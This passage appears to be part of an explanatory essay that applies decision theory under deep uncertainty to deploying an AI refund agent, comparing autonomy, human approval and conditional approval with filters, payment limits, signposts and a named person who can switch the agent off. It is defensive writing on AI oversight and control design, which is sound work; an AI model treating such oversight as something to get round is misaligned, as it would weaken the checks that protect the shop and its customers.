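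In the refund table, the entry of −60 for conflicting instructions is an average. It might describe a loss of $10 on nine such days in ten and a loss of $510 on the tenth. Listing the two kinds of day separately would make the worst case for acting alone −510. Helgeson describes a trade-off. Experts can give more credible probabilities for a few broad conditions, but each condition then covers a mixture of results that is harder to value.

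Stress tests that begin with one plan can also bias the comparison for or against it. The three conditions in the table came from testing the agent, so they include those that trouble it, but nobody tested the staff. During a holiday rush, staff might approve refunds without reading them, and the shop might lose $80 a day under human approval when the agent alone would have earned $90. If the shop adds that condition, human approval has a worst case of −$80, against −$60 for the agent alone, and a maximum regret of $170, against $100. Under both cautious rules, the shop should then let the agent act alone.

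Helgeson reports that defenders answer this objection by advising analysts to repeat the analysis with each plan in turn as the starting point, so that decision makers see the problem from several sides. This is good advice especially for AI deployments, where human review is often the default safeguard and may never have been stress-tested itself. However, repeating the analysis takes more work and may leave the shop with several tables that point to different plans.

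### When one outcome is catastrophic or irreversible

The forecast in the worked example was easy because the losses were small. Suppose the agent, when acting alone, also has some chance of doing $1 million of damage and closing the shop for good, and that human approval would prevent this. If instructions conflict on 10 percent of days, acting alone is otherwise better by $8 a day. The shop should therefore let the agent act alone only if the disaster is rarer than

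8 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1 day in 125,000

The forecast still only has to show which side of a threshold the shop is on, but the shop would need 375,000 days without a disaster, or about 1,000 years, to be 95 percent confident of the answer. Decision scaling makes forecasting easier when the threshold falls among common events, but it helps much less when the events around it are too rare to test.

A shop owner may reasonably ignore a ruinous failure that happens once in 125,000 days. But if 10,000 shops use the same agent, its developer can expect one of them to be ruined about every 12 or 13 days.

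The rules without probabilities also handle catastrophes badly. Satisficing counts a loss of $60 and the loss of the whole business as one failure each. The best-worst-case rule can't choose between plans if someone can imagine a disaster under every one, much as it could not separate Adelaide's plans. Regret can be zero even in a catastrophe. In Mogensen and Thorstad's example, a runaway greenhouse effect makes the planet uninhabitable but turns out to have been unavoidable, so no policy would have done better. They conclude that the threshold for a catastrophe should not depend on which options are available.

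It makes sense, then, for the shop to rule out plans that could end in catastrophe before it compares earnings. But this brings back some of the forecasting that the rules were supposed to avoid. No plan would pass if every imaginable disaster counted, so someone has to judge which disasters are plausible enough to count. That judgement can be rougher than a probability, but people can disagree about it just as strongly.

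The shop can sometimes avoid the judgement by limiting the damage. If the payment system refuses to pay out more than $2,000 in one day, the shop can't lose more than that in a day through payments, even from a failure nobody predicted. If the system also holds each payment for 24 hours, staff can cancel a mistaken payment before it becomes final. The shop can set both limits without listing possible failures or estimating how likely they are. The limits don't reduce harm by other routes, such as an agent emailing one customer's address to another.

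### Approval with conditions

A company can also approve an agent for some uses and change the terms later, rather than choosing between full independence and full supervision. Helgeson describes a planning method built on this idea, called adaptive policymaking, using Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport as an example. The basic plan is to build a new runway. More noise is certain, so the airport pays for insulation from the start. The main airline might move its hub to Paris, so the airport attracts other carriers as a precaution. The airport also monitors aircraft emissions and raises landing fees for the dirtiest planes if emissions rise by more than 10 percent.

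The refund shop could start by limiting when it uses the agent. It might let the agent pay refunds alone, except those with conflicting instructions, which would go to staff. If a filter catches 90 percent of those exceptions, and earnings change in proportion, the shop would earn 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 60, or $30, on a day with conflicting instructions.

| Plan | Calm | Tool faults | Conflicting instructions |
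|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 100 | 70 | −60 |
| Human approval | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Approval with conditions | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The conditional plan is never worse than acting alone and is better in one condition, so the shop can rule out acting alone without using probabilities. Compared with human approval, the conditional plan has a lower maximum regret (10 rather than 30) and does at least as well under satisficing with a threshold of either $0 or $65. It also has the higher expected value unless instructions conflict on more than two-thirds of days. Only the best-worst-case rule still favours human approval, by $40 to $30. Finding a better plan removed most of the disagreement between the rules, which is the kind of progress Helgeson expects from work on the decision table.

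This result depends on how many conflicts the filter catches. If it caught only 60 percent of them, the shop would earn nothing on days with conflicts, and the maximum regret would rise to 40, above that of human approval. The result also assumes that the filter raises no false alarms, which would send ordinary refunds to staff and reduce earnings on calm days. The filter therefore needs its own stress test, with conflicts worded in ways its designers didn't choose.

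The approval should also include signposts, such as how often instructions conflict, how many conflicts the filter misses, and whether staff are keeping up. The level at which each signpost triggers a change depends on the decision rule. *How robust is a robust policy?* (Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt, 2016) makes this point about adaptive policies in general. A shop that uses expected value and lets the agent act alone would return to human approval when conflicts approach one day in six, while a shop that chooses the option with the best worst case would never have let the agent act alone. Managers may not notice that they have never agreed on a decision rule until they try to agree on a trigger.

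The last part is a plan for failures that neither the tests nor the signposts cover. It includes the payment limit, the 24-hour delay, staff who can take over, and a named person who can switch the agent off. The shop should also write down the conditions it has not tested, such as a long outage during a holiday rush, and require human approval whenever one of them occurs.

AI developers already use thresholds in a similar way. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has an early warning threshold for automated research. As with a conditional approval, the company decides in advance what would change its precautions. But the threshold concerns what a model can do, whereas the shop's signposts concern the conditions in which its agent works and how well its safeguards perform. A new tool or a change of instructions could make a deployment much more dangerous even if the model stayed below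 a capability threshold.

Anthropic's threshold is also much harder to measure than the age of a database. METR, for example, was unsure whether the July models had already crossed it. If a company and its reviewer can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, the precautions it triggers may come too late to protect anyone. When the shop can't measure a signpost, it can return to human approval until it can. Similarly, a developer could apply the stricter precautions whenever its tests can't show that a model is still below the threshold.
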